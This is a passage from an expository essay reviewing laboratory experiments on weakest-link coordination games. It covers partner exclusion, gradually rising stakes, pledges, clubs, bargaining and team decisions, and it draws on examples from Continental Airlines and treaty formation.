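Their complacency lowered their earnings. Groups that were never offered messages earned about 210 points per member each period, and groups that chose not to buy them earned 220. Groups with free messages earned 254, and groups that paid for messages earned 281 after the fee. When Fehr let some groups vote again, only 28 percent of the players in unsuccessful groups wanted messages. None of those groups got them, and all of them stayed at low effort.

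Groups did better with paid messages than with free ones, which is harder to interpret. Fehr thinks players trust messages more when their group has chosen to have them. But groups were more likely to get messages if more of their members had voted for them, so the nine groups that paid weren't a random sample. Members who voted for messages had mostly done badly before, which should have made success less likely, though they may also have been more alert to the risk.

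### Choosing whom to play with

Fehr's players could do nothing about a member who kept choosing a low number except talk. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, let players refuse to deal with one another. In each round, players at Maastricht University chose a number from 1 to 7 and also marked the members they wanted as partners. Two people became partners only if both had marked each other. A player's earnings, in points, were:

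**(number of partners ÷ number of other members) × [20 × (lowest number among the player and their partners) − 10 × (the player's own number) + 60]**

When everyone is a partner, this is the 1990 rule. A player with no partners earns nothing. Groups of 8 and 24 played 30 rounds, and everyone could look up the past choices of all players, including non-partners.

Suppose seven players in a group of eight choose 7 and Dawn chooses 4. All eight have accepted each other, so Dawn earns 100 points and the others earn 70. In the second round, the seven refuse Dawn. Each now has six partners out of a possible seven and earns six sevenths of 130, or about 111 points. Dawn earns nothing, whatever number she chooses.

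In the third round, Dawn asks to be everyone's partner again and chooses 7. If the others still refuse her, choosing 7 doesn't reduce her earnings, because the rule multiplies the cost of effort by her share of partners, which is zero. But they can all see her choice. In the fourth round, they accept her and everyone earns 130. Dawn has no reason to go back to 4, since she would earn less if everyone else stayed at 7.

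Whether the seven should exclude her depends on how likely she is to stay at 4. Had they kept her, they would have earned 130 each if she had moved up by herself and 70 if she had stayed. Considering that round alone, excluding her gives them higher expected earnings only if she is more than 31 percent likely to stay. In a group of 24, excluding one member reduces each of the others' earnings by only a twenty-third, so a 9 percent chance that she stays is enough. A bigger group is still more likely to contain somebody who chooses low, but its other members each lose a smaller share of their earnings by excluding that person.

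Theory gave little reason to expect that letting players choose their partners would help. Partner choice greatly increases the number of equilibria, because players can also split into separate clubs, each with its own common number. Riedl and colleagues worked out that if players usually chose their best reply but occasionally made mistakes, the equilibrium that would survive in the long run, in both versions of the game, was the one in which everyone is everyone's partner and chooses 1.

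The players did something quite different:

| | 8 players, fixed group | 8 players, free choice of partners | 24 players, fixed group | 24 players, free choice of partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of groups** | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| **Average number chosen** | 4.00 | 6.85 | 1.78 | 6.83 |
| **Average minimum** | 2.93 | 6.27 | 1.00 | 5.41 |
| **Average group earnings per round (points)** | 629.5 | 913.1 | 1,492.6 | 2,443.6 |
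| **Share of the highest possible earnings** | 61% | 88% | 48% | 78% |

Nine of the ten groups of eight that could choose partners reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. In the fixed groups of 24, the minimum was 1 in every round, and members earned less on average than they would have if everyone had chosen 1 from the start. When players in groups of 24 could choose partners, at least 98.6 percent of them chose 7 from the ninth round until the last, when a few lowered their numbers.

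Riedl and colleagues report a 40 to 60 percent gain in welfare, meaning a group's total earnings. Based on the averages in the table, the gain was 45 percent for groups of eight and 64 percent for groups of 24. These figures include the costly early rounds. In the larger groups, only 59 percent of possible partnerships existed in the third round, and total earnings didn't overtake those of the fixed groups until the sixth. By the eleventh round, almost all possible partnerships existed.

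The fixed groups of eight did better than those in Weber's table, which all fell to 1. Three of the eight groups in Maastricht reached 7 for part of the middle of the game. They had 30 rounds and saw every choice, and half of Berninghaus and Ehrhart's groups of eight also reached the top in 30 rounds. The benefit of choosing partners is therefore an increase from three groups in eight to nine in ten, and a comparison with Weber's groups would overstate it. The benefit is still large, and the difference in average minimum is statistically significant with each group as one observation (p = 0.003). The evidence is weaker for the groups of 24, where the p-value is 0.10, the lowest that a two-tailed test can give with three groups on each side.

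### How exclusion raised effort

Riedl and colleagues looked at every pair of players in the groups of eight, three rounds at a time. They compared the numbers the two players chose in the first round, checked whether one refused the other in the second, and looked at what the refused player chose in the third.

| The player's number in the first round | How often the other refused them in the second | Share of refused players with a higher number in the third |
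|---|---|---|
| **At least as high as the other's** | 0.6% (89 of 14,738) | 14% |
| **Lower than the other's, but not the lowest among the other's partners** | 23.6% (21 of 89) | 81% |
| **Lower than the other's, and the lowest among the other's partners** | 38.5% (105 of 273) | 72% |

Players almost never refused someone who had chosen as high a number as they had. They refused players who had chosen lower numbers much more often, and most of those refused then raised their numbers. Refused players rarely gave up or retaliated. In more than 80 percent of cases, they asked the person who had refused them to partner with them again.

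The last column doesn't prove that exclusion caused the rise, because numbers were rising generally in these groups. Some low choosers would have moved up anyway, as players at the minimum often did in Berninghaus and Ehrhart's longest game, which had no threat of exclusion. A better test would compare low choosers whom somebody excluded with low choosers whom everyone accepted, but Riedl and colleagues had too few who were accepted by everyone. The general rise doesn't explain the difference between groups with and without a choice of partners. That difference shows that the option to exclude works, but not how much of the effect comes from the pressure on low choosers.

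The rest may come from the high choosers. In a fixed group they can respond to a low minimum only by lowering their own numbers, but if they can refuse partners, they can stay at 7. Exclusion can therefore keep effort high both by protecting members from a low choice and by punishing the person who made it.

### Protection without punishment, and the reverse

Some refusals in Maastricht look more like punishment than protection. In 24 percent of cases, players refused someone who wasn't their lowest partner, which doesn't raise a player's minimum unless they also refuse the lowest one. When players ended one or more partnerships, their own earnings fell in the short term in 52 percent of cases. Riedl and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people pay to punish free riders. They add that exclusion can still make sense for someone who only wants to earn more, because an excluded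 player who comes back and chooses 7 is a valuable partner.

In one group of 24, a player kept returning to low numbers, and some members eventually refused them for good. On average, only 5 of the 23 others offered this player a partnership in each round, while everyone else received about 21 offers. The punishment didn't change the player's behavior, but those who had stopped dealing with them lost only a twenty-third of their possible earnings. The low number affected only those who still accepted the player.

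This protection depends on a rule that many real weakest-link problems don't follow. In the experiment, if Andy is Babs's partner and Babs is Carl's, Carl's low number hurts Babs but not Andy. Riedl and colleagues give the example of governments that restrict travel from countries with weak precautions against disease, but a virus can get from Carl's country to Andy's through Babs's. They acknowledge this objection and reply that such spread is unlikely if countries with strong precautions keep contact only among themselves. But then Andy's safety depends on Babs also refusing Carl, which is another coordination problem, whereas a player in the experiment could be safe without anyone else's help.

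On Anarchia, the other owners can stop trading with Carl, but his low dike would still let the sea in. Excluding him would help only if the loss of trade persuaded him to build higher, and until then the others would bear both the flooding and their share of the lost trade.

How much exclusion punishes a player depends on what the player loses. In Maastricht, a player without partners earned nothing, so 1 was no longer a secure choice. If excluded players could instead earn 70 points on their own, the amount that the secure choice pays in the 1990 game, someone who had been choosing 1 would lose nothing by being excluded. Their only reason to change would be the chance of earning 130 inside the group. Members choosing 7 would be just as well protected. Riedl and colleagues didn't vary what excluded players earned, so we can't tell from their experiment how many would have come back on those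 terms.

They also didn't vary the reward for having more partners, and that reward gave people who chose high numbers a reason to take others back. A pair at 7 who refused the rest of a group of eight would earn only about 19 points each. If each person could earn as much in a pair as in a group of eight, the pair would have no reason to risk accepting the other six.

### Leaving a group and merging with another

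People often can't refuse one member of a group and keep the rest. Riedl and colleagues mention a street with one bad neighbor, whom you can escape only by moving away from the good ones too. An employee can likewise choose a team but usually not its other members.

Yang and colleagues gave their players this cruder choice of leaving or merging groups. Leaving protects the person who leaves, but it doesn't remove the low chooser from the group, and it punishes the low chooser and the other remaining members equally.

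Earnings had to rise with group size for this to work, and Yang and colleagues consider such economies of scale necessary for groups to grow voluntarily. Under the 1990 payoffs, a third member adds nothing to the earnings of a pair choosing 7 and might lower them, so the pair should refuse everyone. Weber's pairs grew only because he added members on a fixed schedule.

The large efficient groups grew around small "seed groups" that kept to the highest effort. Some players had doubts at first but eventually adopted the norm, so the seed groups didn't have to keep out every doubter.

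Members of the seed groups also had to avoid using their protection too readily, because one mistake could break up a good group if everybody left the first time the minimum fell. Their shared trust that nobody would panic helped prevent this. The players in Maastricht were tolerant too. When a partner's lower choice had set their minimum, they kept that partner in the next round 61 percent of the time.

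Charness and Yang let players in a public-good game leave their group, vote to exclude a member, or merge with another group if both groups agreed. Contributions were very high on average, and Charness and Yang attribute much of this to the economies of scale. Sustaining cooperation through exclusion is harder in that game than in a minimum-effort game, because a player who returns to a group that contributes can still gain by free riding.

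Yang and colleagues also found that groups coordinated faster after a restart. The large groups in the 1990 experiments and Fehr's unsuccessful groups did no better after restarting, so what players learned the first time seems to have mattered more than the restart itself.

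## Do rising demands, talk or voluntary institutions help?

The owners of Anarchia can't exclude Carl, but they can change how the group decides. They could raise every dike a little each year, promise one another to build high, or set up a council whose members all build to the same height. Experimenters have tested versions of all three in groups with fixed membership.

### Raising the stakes in small steps

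In July 2010, 256 people, mostly students, took part in an experiment at Renmin University of China in Beijing, playing in groups of four. In each period everyone received 20 points and could give a common pool either nothing or an exact amount set by the experimenters, the stake. If all four gave, each got back twice the stake. If anyone gave nothing, those who had given lost their stake. This is a minimum-effort game with two effort levels, nothing and the stake.

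The groups' first six periods differed, but from the seventh period to the twelfth, every group faced a stake of 14 points (12 in two of the 18 sessions). Players learned each period's stake only when that period began, and they didn't know how many periods there would be. After each period, they learned only whether all four members of their group had given.

| Stake in periods 1–6 | Groups | Groups in which all four gave, period 7 | Groups in which all four gave, period 12 | Average points earned per person, periods 1–6 |
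|---|---|---|---|---|
| **14 throughout** | 18 | 3 | 3 | 112 |
| **2 throughout** | 18 | 6 | 6 | 126 |
| **Rising by 2 each period, from 2 to 12** | 18 | 12 | 11 | 144 |

The groups that started at 14 did worse than a person who never gave anything, who would have had 120 points after six periods. The groups with rising stakes earned the most even though their early projects were small.

With each group as one observation, the gradual groups did clearly better at the high stake than the groups that started there (p below 0.01). Their advantage over the groups that jumped from 2 to 14 is less certain (p = 0.06), as is the jump groups' advantage over those that started at 14 (p = 0.18). To check whether the gradual groups succeeded only because they had more money by then, another ten groups started at 14 with a larger show-up fee. Three of the ten succeeded in period 7, so extra money doesn't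 seem to explain the result.

Small differences in how many people gave again led to large differences in how many groups succeeded. In the first period, about 60 percent of people gave when the stake was 14, and more than 90 percent gave when it was 2. If 60 percent of people give and they decide independently, all four members will give in 13 percent of groups, close to the 17 percent observed. When the stake jumped from 2 to 14, the share of people giving fell by about 15 percentage points, but the share of successful groups fell from about 70 percent to 33 percent.

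### What a success at a low stake teaches

The usual calculation of trust doesn't explain why the stake matters. A player gains the stake if the other three give and loses the same amount if any of them doesn't. Whether the stake is 2 points or 14, a player can therefore expect to gain by giving if the chance that all three will give is above one half. If the others decide independently, each must be 79 percent likely to give.

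The experimenters' explanation is that people expect others to be more timid when more is at stake. In their model, each player assumes that each of the others has a limit, the highest stake they are willing to give. A success at a stake of 12 shows that everyone's limit is at least 12, while a failure shows that somebody's is lower.

Suppose Andy thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the other three would all give 2, a 50 percent chance that they would all give 12, and a 40 percent chance that they would all give 14. If the game starts at 14, he gives nothing. If the group has succeeded at 2, he can rule out the cases in which somebody wouldn't give even that, so his estimate for 14 rises from 40 percent to 40 out of 90, or 44 percent, which is still too low. If the group has succeeded at 12, his estimate is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent, and he gives.

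The groups' behavior fits this account. When a group with rising stakes succeeded in one period, it succeeded in the next more than 90 percent of the time. Groups that failed almost never recovered, since their members had learned only that somebody held back.

The experimenters also asked 24 new players at Xiamen University about their expectations. Players who thought the others would give were much more likely to give, and they revised their expectations after each result. Players who started at a higher stake were slightly more doubtful, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gave little support to the assumption that a high stake makes people more pessimistic.

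People learned from success mostly about their own partners and didn't become much more trusting in general. After twelve periods, the experimenters mixed everyone into new groups of four and kept the stake at 14. At first, 86 percent of people from the gradual groups gave, against 74 percent of the others, but the difference disappeared after one period.

Julian Romero reported in 2015 that groups coordinated better when the cost of effort had risen to a given level than when it had fallen to the same level. This is another sign that a group's past affects what it does under identical payoffs, as Crawford's model implies and logit equilibrium does not.

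Whether rising stakes would help a large group coordinate is unknown, because all the Beijing groups had four members. Raising the stakes mostly preserves coordination that the group already achieved at the lowest stake. If 92 percent of people give 2 points, all four members of a group do so 72 percent of the time, but all twelve members of a larger group do so only 37 percent of the time. When a group adds members slowly, existing members have only one new person to worry about, whereas raising the stake makes them unsure about everyone again. A large group might therefore need both slow growth and rising stakes, but no experiment described here combines them.

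### Talk before and after the choice

Talk may not resolve strategic uncertainty, because a promise to choose 7 can reveal little about what a player will do. If Dawn plans to choose 4, she still gains when the others choose at least 4 rather than less, so she has reason to say 7 to encourage them. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about the stag hunt. Players who recognize this incentive will discount each other's promises.

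Coalition members will have to discount each other's messages more in bigger groups. In Fehr's merged groups of six, 31 percent of the free messages were untrue at first. If each message is independently true with a probability of 0.69, the chance that five other members' messages are all true is 16 percent. For nine other members, it is less than 4 percent. Most of Fehr's groups succeeded anyway, probably because members could send new messages every period and learn whom to trust. Feltovich and Grossman found in 2015 that the benefit of communication can shrink as groups get larger.

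An experiment in Vienna tried pledges in groups of ten. Each person had 20 tokens, and everyone lost €15 unless all ten contributed at least a required number. In some groups, players knew the required number was 15. In others, chance determined it and players knew only the range. Players made two decisions, the second in a new group. Before the second, they saw how much each of the others pledged to contribute and what total each proposed for the group.

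Pledges made success more likely, especially in this weakest-link version of the game. In another version, the group's total counted, so generous members could make up for others. Groups of ten that knew the threshold did very well with pledges, but groups that didn't know it almost never reached it. People were more likely to keep a pledge if others had made similar ones.

The first result shows that ten people can coordinate through talk alone when there is an obvious number to aim at. Experience may explain part of the improvement, since the players had already made one decision without communicating, although they had received no feedback on it. The second result is a reason for caution when nobody knows how much effort is enough, because ten people who all want to avoid the loss can reasonably aim at different numbers, and only the lowest counts toward avoiding it.

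Talk may also come too late. In *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval (2012) gave groups a new option after most had already coordinated badly. Some groups could communicate for free after seeing each other's efforts, but this brought no lasting improvement. Others could fine one another, with each fine costing the punished member twice what it cost the punisher, and their efficiency rose substantially. Fehr's successful messages may have worked better because they came before each choice and announced a specific number.

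In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) tried to make talk more credible without fines by asking players to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth before exchanging messages in a classic coordination game. Coordination rose by nearly 50 percent, messages were more truthful, and recipients trusted them more.

Advice from earlier players is another form of talk. In an experiment published in 2009, Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher had one generation of players advise the next. They compared private advice with advice that was almost or fully common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew everyone else had it. Caparrós and colleagues list such advice among the remedies for coordination failure. Common knowledge matters here for the same reason that Weber's entrants needed to know that the incumbents knew what the entrants had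 seen. If Andy hears privately that 7 is best, he learns something he could have read off the payoff table, but if he knows that Babs, Carl and Dawn have heard it too, he has a reason to expect them to act on it.

### Seeing choices and committing in stages

Players can coordinate without promises if they can all watch one another act. In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, Deck and Nikiforakis (2011) found that almost all groups reached the efficient equilibrium when everyone could see everyone else's choices in real time. When people sat in a circle and could see only their immediate neighbors, they did no better than groups without monitoring. Each player needs to know the lowest choice in the group, and someone who sees only their neighbors may miss it.

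In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) had players communicate before a minimum-effort game and gradually commit to what they said. These players earned significantly more and reached higher efficiency than groups using several kinds of nonbinding talk. In theory, too, adding this stage makes the efficient outcome the only prediction.

A simplified example shows how visible commitments can do this. Suppose the four dike owners are at level 1, where each earns 70 cents under the 1990 payoffs, and can take turns committing to one more step. If the other three have already committed to 2, Dawn gains by joining them, since the step costs her 10 cents and earns her 20. Carl can foresee this, so he also steps up once Andy and Babs have. Babs steps up because she can foresee Carl's move, and Andy because he can foresee hers. By the same reasoning,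 they go from 2 to 3 and on to 7.

The reasoning would work as well if they each committed straight to 7, one after the other. Small steps matter when Andy isn't quite sure that Dawn will follow. If he commits to 7 and she stays at 1, he loses 60 cents compared with the secure choice. If he commits to 2 and she stays at 1, he loses 10 cents and knows to stop. He needs the same even chance of success to take either gamble, but with the smaller one he learns the same thing about Dawn while risking a sixth as much.

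The dike owners can build in stages because a wall is visible and stays up. A promise to keep effort high next year is harder to make in stages, since each person can take it back.

### A club that binds only its members

Caparrós and colleagues tested an institution that relies on commitment and has no power to punish. They placed 272 people at the University of Innsbruck in 34 groups of eight, which stayed together for 20 rounds. Every group played the ordinary game for the first ten rounds. In each of the last ten, 17 groups could form a club, while the other 17 kept playing the ordinary game. About half the groups of each kind had the 1990 payoffs, and the rest had the harsher version, in which anyone who chooses above the minimum earns nothing.

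In rounds with clubs, everyone first decided whether to join. The joiners then learned how many they were, and each chose whether to confirm. If any joiner declined, no club formed and everyone chose alone. If all confirmed, each member proposed a number from 1 to 7, and the lowest proposal became every member's number. Outsiders chose their own numbers at the same time, without knowing the club's. Everyone's earnings still depended on the lowest number in the whole group, so the club couldn't protect its members from an outsider who chose a low number.

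In a club of all eight, high proposals carry no risk. If Andy proposes 7 and Dawn's 4 is the lowest proposal, the club sets everyone's number at 4 and each member earns 100 cents. In the ordinary game, Andy would have paid for his 7 and earned 70 cents. Proposing 7 in a full club never earns a member less than a lower proposal would, and it earns more if everyone else proposes above that lower number.

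A single outsider brings the risk back. If seven members settle on 7 and the outsider chooses 1, each member earns 10 cents. The outsider's payoff depends on the lowest of seven separate proposals, much like that of any player in an ordinary group of eight. For the outsider to prefer 7 to 1, each member must be 91 percent likely to propose 7, although members have less reason than usual to propose low numbers. When people's choices contain almost no noise, logit equilibrium predicts that everyone ends up at 1 if there is even one outsider and at 7 if there is none.

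| | 1990 payoffs | Harsher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups that could form clubs** | 9 | 8 |
| **Clubs attempted in ten rounds** | 90 | 78 |
| **Clubs confirmed** | 80 | 48 |
| **Confirmed, of attempts with all eight people** | 41 of 44 | 45 of 46 |
| **Confirmed, of attempts with two to seven people** | 39 of 46 | 3 of 32 |
| **Average minimum in full clubs** | 5.63 | 5.51 |
| **Average minimum in all ten rounds** | 4.43 | 3.54 |
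| **Average minimum in groups without the option, same rounds** | 1.48 | 1.67 |

Under the 1990 payoffs, at least two people in every group tried to form a club in every round, and they usually went ahead even if some of the eight stayed out. Under the harsher payoffs, a member of a partial club earns nothing if an outsider chooses even one step lower, so members almost always withdrew when anyone was missing.

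Their caution seems to have pushed those groups toward full membership. Under the harsher payoffs, full clubs became more common from round to round, and no smaller club survived after the thirteenth round. Under the 1990 payoffs, full clubs became less common with time. People lose little by staying out of a group that tolerates outsiders, but under a rule of "everyone or no one", a single refusal stops the group from forming.

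The averages in the table imply that the minimum under the harsher payoffs was 1 in practically every round without a full club. Under the 1990 payoffs, the minimum in such rounds averaged about 3.4, so partial clubs, or the habits they left behind, may have helped. This comparison doesn't prove that clubs caused the difference, because groups whose members already trusted one another may have found it easier to form a full club.

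The comparison with groups that never had the option is better evidence. Treating each group as one observation, the difference in the average minimum is significant under the 1990 payoffs (p = 0.01). It isn't under the harsher payoffs (p = 0.13), mainly because one of the groups without clubs chose 7 in all 20 rounds. The other eight must have averaged almost exactly 1. Dropping the group that always chose 7 makes the difference significant, but dropping a group after seeing the results is open to question.

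Under the 1990 payoffs, the minimum in the last round did not differ significantly from the minimum in round 10, just before clubs became possible. The clubs seem to have stopped a decline in those groups more than they reversed one. Under the harsher payoffs, the minimum was significantly higher in the last round than in round 10, a recovery that groups of eight rarely manage.

The full clubs still fell short of 7. Strategic uncertainty can't explain this, because members lost nothing by proposing 7 if others proposed less. Some may have misunderstood the rule, or kept proposing the kind of number that had been prudent for the previous ten rounds. In 1990, a few people also chose low numbers even when effort was free. Because the lowest of the eight proposals is binding, one such person is enough to keep a club below 7.

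Caparrós and colleagues think a noisy-choice equilibrium with fairly error-prone players explains the results best, since it predicts that clubs help without solving the problem. But it greatly underestimates how much they help. For the last five rounds under the 1990 payoffs, their fitted model predicts an average minimum of about 1.0 with clubs available, while the players reached 4.4.

### Bargaining over what the group produces

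All the games so far give every member the same return from the minimum. In *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis, 2025), groups of five decided how to share the return. Each person had 60 tokens and chose how many to contribute, and the group received ten times the lowest contribution. In the control condition the members split this equally, so each extra token in the lowest contribution returned 2 tokens to every member, the same ratio of return to cost as in the 1990 experiment.

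In the other conditions, a randomly chosen member proposed a division, which took effect if at least three of the five members voted for it. If they rejected it, a new proposer was chosen at random. The players, in Maastricht, played ten games with new partners each time, so nobody could build a reputation. Some groups saw everyone's contributions before they bargained, some didn't, and some saw them and also received 150 extra tokens to share.

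| | Equal split | Bargaining, contributions visible | Bargaining, visible, 150 extra tokens | Bargaining, contributions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 45 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| **Average contribution, first game** | 34.8 | 33.0 | 38.0 | 31.1 |
| **Average contribution, all ten games** | 16.8 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 17.7 |
| **Average minimum implied by these figures** | 4 | 25 | 30 | 8 |
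| **Efficiency** | 43% | 60% | 65% | 48% |

Bargaining kept contributions up only when people could see who had contributed what. Contributions began at about the same level in every condition, so people didn't foresee that bargaining would help. They learned this from the divisions that passed. When contributions were visible, each extra token a person contributed was associated with about 1.75 more tokens in their share, compared with about 0.44 under an equal split.

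The efficiency figures are less impressive than they look, because the formula that Baranski and colleagues use gives 50 percent to a group in which nobody contributes. The control groups did worse than if they had contributed nothing, and the groups with visible bargaining captured only a fifth of the possible gain, or three tenths with the extra tokens. Their average contribution was far above their average minimum, and the excess was wasted. The very small p-values in the comparison also deserve some caution, because each condition had only three or four sessions.

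Most of the good incentives came from people who had contributed a lot. Their proposals rewarded contributions more strongly, left less for themselves, and made up 75 percent of the proposals that passed. In another condition, 70 new participants could endorse group members to raise their chance of proposing. Contributions rose in three of the six sessions and fell in the other three, ending up higher where high contributors had received more of the early endorsements. Giving people a chance of proposing in proportion to their contribution worked better than endorsements, and raised average contributions above those in the original bargaining groups.

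Baranski and colleagues infer that unequal treatment of high contributors explains the usual decline better than strategic uncertainty does, but their design can't quite separate the two. With an equal split, tokens above the minimum are wasted, while a bargaining majority that rewards contributions compensates people for them. If five people each contribute 30 tokens and share in proportion to their contributions, each earns 90. If one of them contributes 31 instead, that person earns about 90.6, even though the minimum hasn't moved. Members of such a group therefore have a reason to contribute more than the others, which players in the standard game never have.

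This remedy works only if the group has a product it can divide unequally. Partners in a firm can give a smaller share of the profit to whoever held up the project. The owners of Anarchia have no such product, so they would have to reward the builders of high dikes with something else, such as money or trade.

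## Do the laboratory results carry over to firms and states?

Most players in these experiments were students who made their own decisions and played for small sums. Governments choose policies under different conditions, and experimenters have tested the effects of some of these differences.

| Difference | In the laboratory | Among governments | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stakes** | A few dollars or euros | Security, revenue, elections | Stakes five times higher made no clear difference in Copenhagen |
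| **Size and benefits** | Usually equal | Very unequal | Small inequalities can upset coordination |
| **Who decides** | One person | Ministries, legislatures, voters | Teams do better than individuals if their members want the same thing |
| **Visible actions** | Often only the minimum | Some public, some secret | Seeing everyone's choices helps a lot, seeing only neighbors' doesn't |
| **Communication** | Usually none | Constant | Free messages helped most groups of six |
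| **Repetition** | 10 to 90 rounds | Few chances to start again | Results conflict |

Higher stakes don't in themselves change how much a player needs to trust the others before choosing 7. But a player who loses 60 cents can win it back in the next round. A government facing a loss it couldn't recover from, which no laboratory can reproduce, would want much better than even odds that the others would cooperate.

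Even slightly unequal benefits can make coordination harder. Crawford and two colleagues reported in 2008 that an obvious label helped pairs match their choices when both earned the same from matching, but not when their payoffs differed slightly. Another experiment used Brandts and Cooper's game, but made effort cheaper for some employees than for others. The researchers expected the employees with the lowest costs to lead the group out of low effort, but those with the most common cost did so, and the inequality mattered little over time. If governments behave similarly, the state that gives up the least by restraining itself may not be the one others follow.

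Governments can talk to each other, which is the difference from the laboratory that most clearly favors them. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann found in 2007 that free messages could bring even groups of nine to the efficient outcome. Repetition favors governments less. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years, so ten rounds at that pace would take fifty years.

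### When teams decide

A government is a group of people who must agree among themselves before it acts. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2008), in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, tested whether this matters by having groups of five play the 1990 game for 20 periods at the University of Cologne. In some groups each player was an individual, and in others each was a team of three people who discussed their choice by electronic chat and then entered a single number. Every team member earned the full amount in the payoff table, so a person's incentives were the same in both versions.

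| | Five individuals | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups, 1990 payoffs** | 18 | 9 |
| **Average first choice** | 5.98 | 6.53 |
| **Average minimum** | 3.91 | 5.79 |
| **Average earnings per person and period** | 92.6 | 114.9 |
| **Periods in which all five chose the same number** | 41% | 69% |
| **Groups, harsher payoffs** | 6 | 6 |
| **Average minimum, harsher payoffs** | 1.30 | 3.42 |

Under the 1990 payoffs, the difference in the minimum between teams and individuals is significant at the 5 percent level, with each group as one observation. Under the harsher payoffs, where anyone above the minimum earns nothing, the difference in the minimum isn't significant, but the difference in earnings is. Individuals averaged 53 points a period under the harsher payoffs, less than the 70 they could have earned by always choosing 1, while teams averaged 85.

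Feri and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices. In their estimates, teams gave more weight to what they would have earned from numbers they hadn't chosen, and were more likely to pick the most promising number. Individuals gave up sooner after a bad period. The study had grown to 1,101 participants by publication in 2010, and teams still coordinated much better than individuals.

Each group of teams contained fifteen people, about as many as the large groups of 1990, in which the minimum always fell to 1. Teams cut the number of independent choices from fifteen to five. A player then prefers 7 to 1 if each of the others is at least 84 percent likely to choose 7, instead of 95 percent. A coalition of states gets this advantage automatically, since even a country of 50 million people chooses one policy.

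A country gets the advantage only if it can settle on a policy. The three members of each Cologne team earned the same amount, so they had no financial reason to disagree, and they failed to agree in only 3 of 3,900 decisions across the study's six games. In cabinets and parliaments, by contrast, the same policy can benefit some members and hurt others.

Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson came closer to this in a stag hunt between two groups of two people, where each member voted separately. Groups did better than individuals playing alone if one vote for the stag was enough, but worse if both members had to vote for it. If each person were 70 percent likely to vote for the stag, a group that needed one vote would choose it 91 percent of the time, and a group that needed both would choose it 49 percent of the time.

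States usually join treaties under something like the second rule and sometimes leave them under something like its reverse. In the United States, joining a treaty requires the approval of the president and two thirds of the senators voting, but George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. Elections also add doubt, because a new government can replace a trusted partner while the number of members stays the same. McCarter and Sheremeta's experiment suggests that such replacements lower effort.

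### Experienced managers and a late airline

Students may also be worse at restoring coordination than the people who run organizations. Cooper (2006), in *Are experienced managers experts at overcoming coordination failure?*, compared undergraduates with executive MBA students who had at least ten years of work experience, including five as supervisors. Each played the manager of a laboratory firm whose employees had already fallen to low effort, and tried to raise their effort with bonuses or messages.

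The experienced managers succeeded significantly faster than the undergraduates without paying more. They were simply more likely to send the kind of message that also worked best for the undergraduates. In related work, Brandts and Cooper found that good messages asked for a specific high effort level and pointed out that everyone would gain from it.

Cooper's results suggest that experiments with students understate what skilled leaders can do. But the managers in his experiments ranked above the employees and set their pay. A group of states has no such manager, though a respected member or a secretariat could send the same messages.

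Continental Airlines is the best-known case from a real firm. In 1994 it had the worst average on-time record of the ten US airlines the government ranked. In February 1995 it promised every full-time employee $65 for each month it finished in the top five. Employees collected the bonus in 10 of the first 12 months (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2011, *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*).

Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, present evidence that the scheme raised performance. Economists would normally expect such a scheme to fail, since one of 35,000 hourly workers can hardly affect the ranking and gets the bonus whether or not they work harder. Knez and Simester argue that employees worked in autonomous groups whose members could monitor one another.

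Brandts (2009), in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations*, treats the airline case as a coordination problem. A late departure ties up the gate, crew and equipment that other flights need, and connecting flights may have to wait for its passengers, so hard work by one group is wasted if another is slow. With a company-wide bonus, all the groups learned at once that the others also had a reason to work harder. Brandts cites a study of steel plants with a similar problem, where one careless employee can stop an entire production line.

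Continental is weaker evidence about large groups than its 35,000 employees would suggest. A single flight resembles a minimum-effort game, because it can't leave until the last crew has finished. But the bonus depended on the share of all flights that arrived less than 15 minutes late, so a slow crew in one city couldn't undo everyone else's work. Continental had many small minimum-effort games, linked by a bonus that depended on something closer to average performance.

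Along with the bonus, Continental lengthened the time between flights and replaced or rotated the senior manager at every airport. Forbes and colleagues point out that all three changes may have contributed to the improvement.

They also found that employees targeted the measure itself. When a Continental plane landed on course to be 15 to 16 minutes late, it took about 13 percent less time to reach the gate than planes with expected delays under 10 minutes. Employees did not hurry planes that were much later. Only part of the gain was real, and the rest came from false reporting. Forbes and colleagues saw no such pattern at airlines without bonuses, or at three airlines that later offered bonuses only for first or second place, which their employees almost never won.

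In the laboratory, the computer records every choice correctly, so a group told that its minimum was 7 knows that everyone chose 7. In a real group, the reported minimum may be 7 because a member has learned how to appear to meet that level. A coalition that judges its members by a fixed limit should expect them to cluster just inside it, and would need some way to check members' reports about themselves.

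### Do treaties that start small become deeper?

Political scientists had a theory of gradual growth before Weber published his experiment. It starts from a possible trade-off between an agreement's breadth (how many members it has) and its depth (how much it demands of them). If everyone must agree, adding reluctant members tends to weaken the terms.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, observe that international organizations rarely start at full size. They show why states might prefer to admit members one at a time, according to their preferences, and argue that this can greatly reduce the trade-off between breadth of membership and depth of cooperation.

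A made-up example shows how the order in which states join can matter. Suppose five states would ideally cut a pollutant by 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent, and each dislikes a policy more the further it is from that ideal. If all five negotiate together and need unanimity, the least willing state will accept at most 4 percent, since beyond that it prefers no cut. If the two most willing states start alone, they can agree on 8 percent. The third state prefers 8 percent to no agreement, so it joins. The fourth is indifferent, and the fifth would join only if membership brought something else, such as access to a market.

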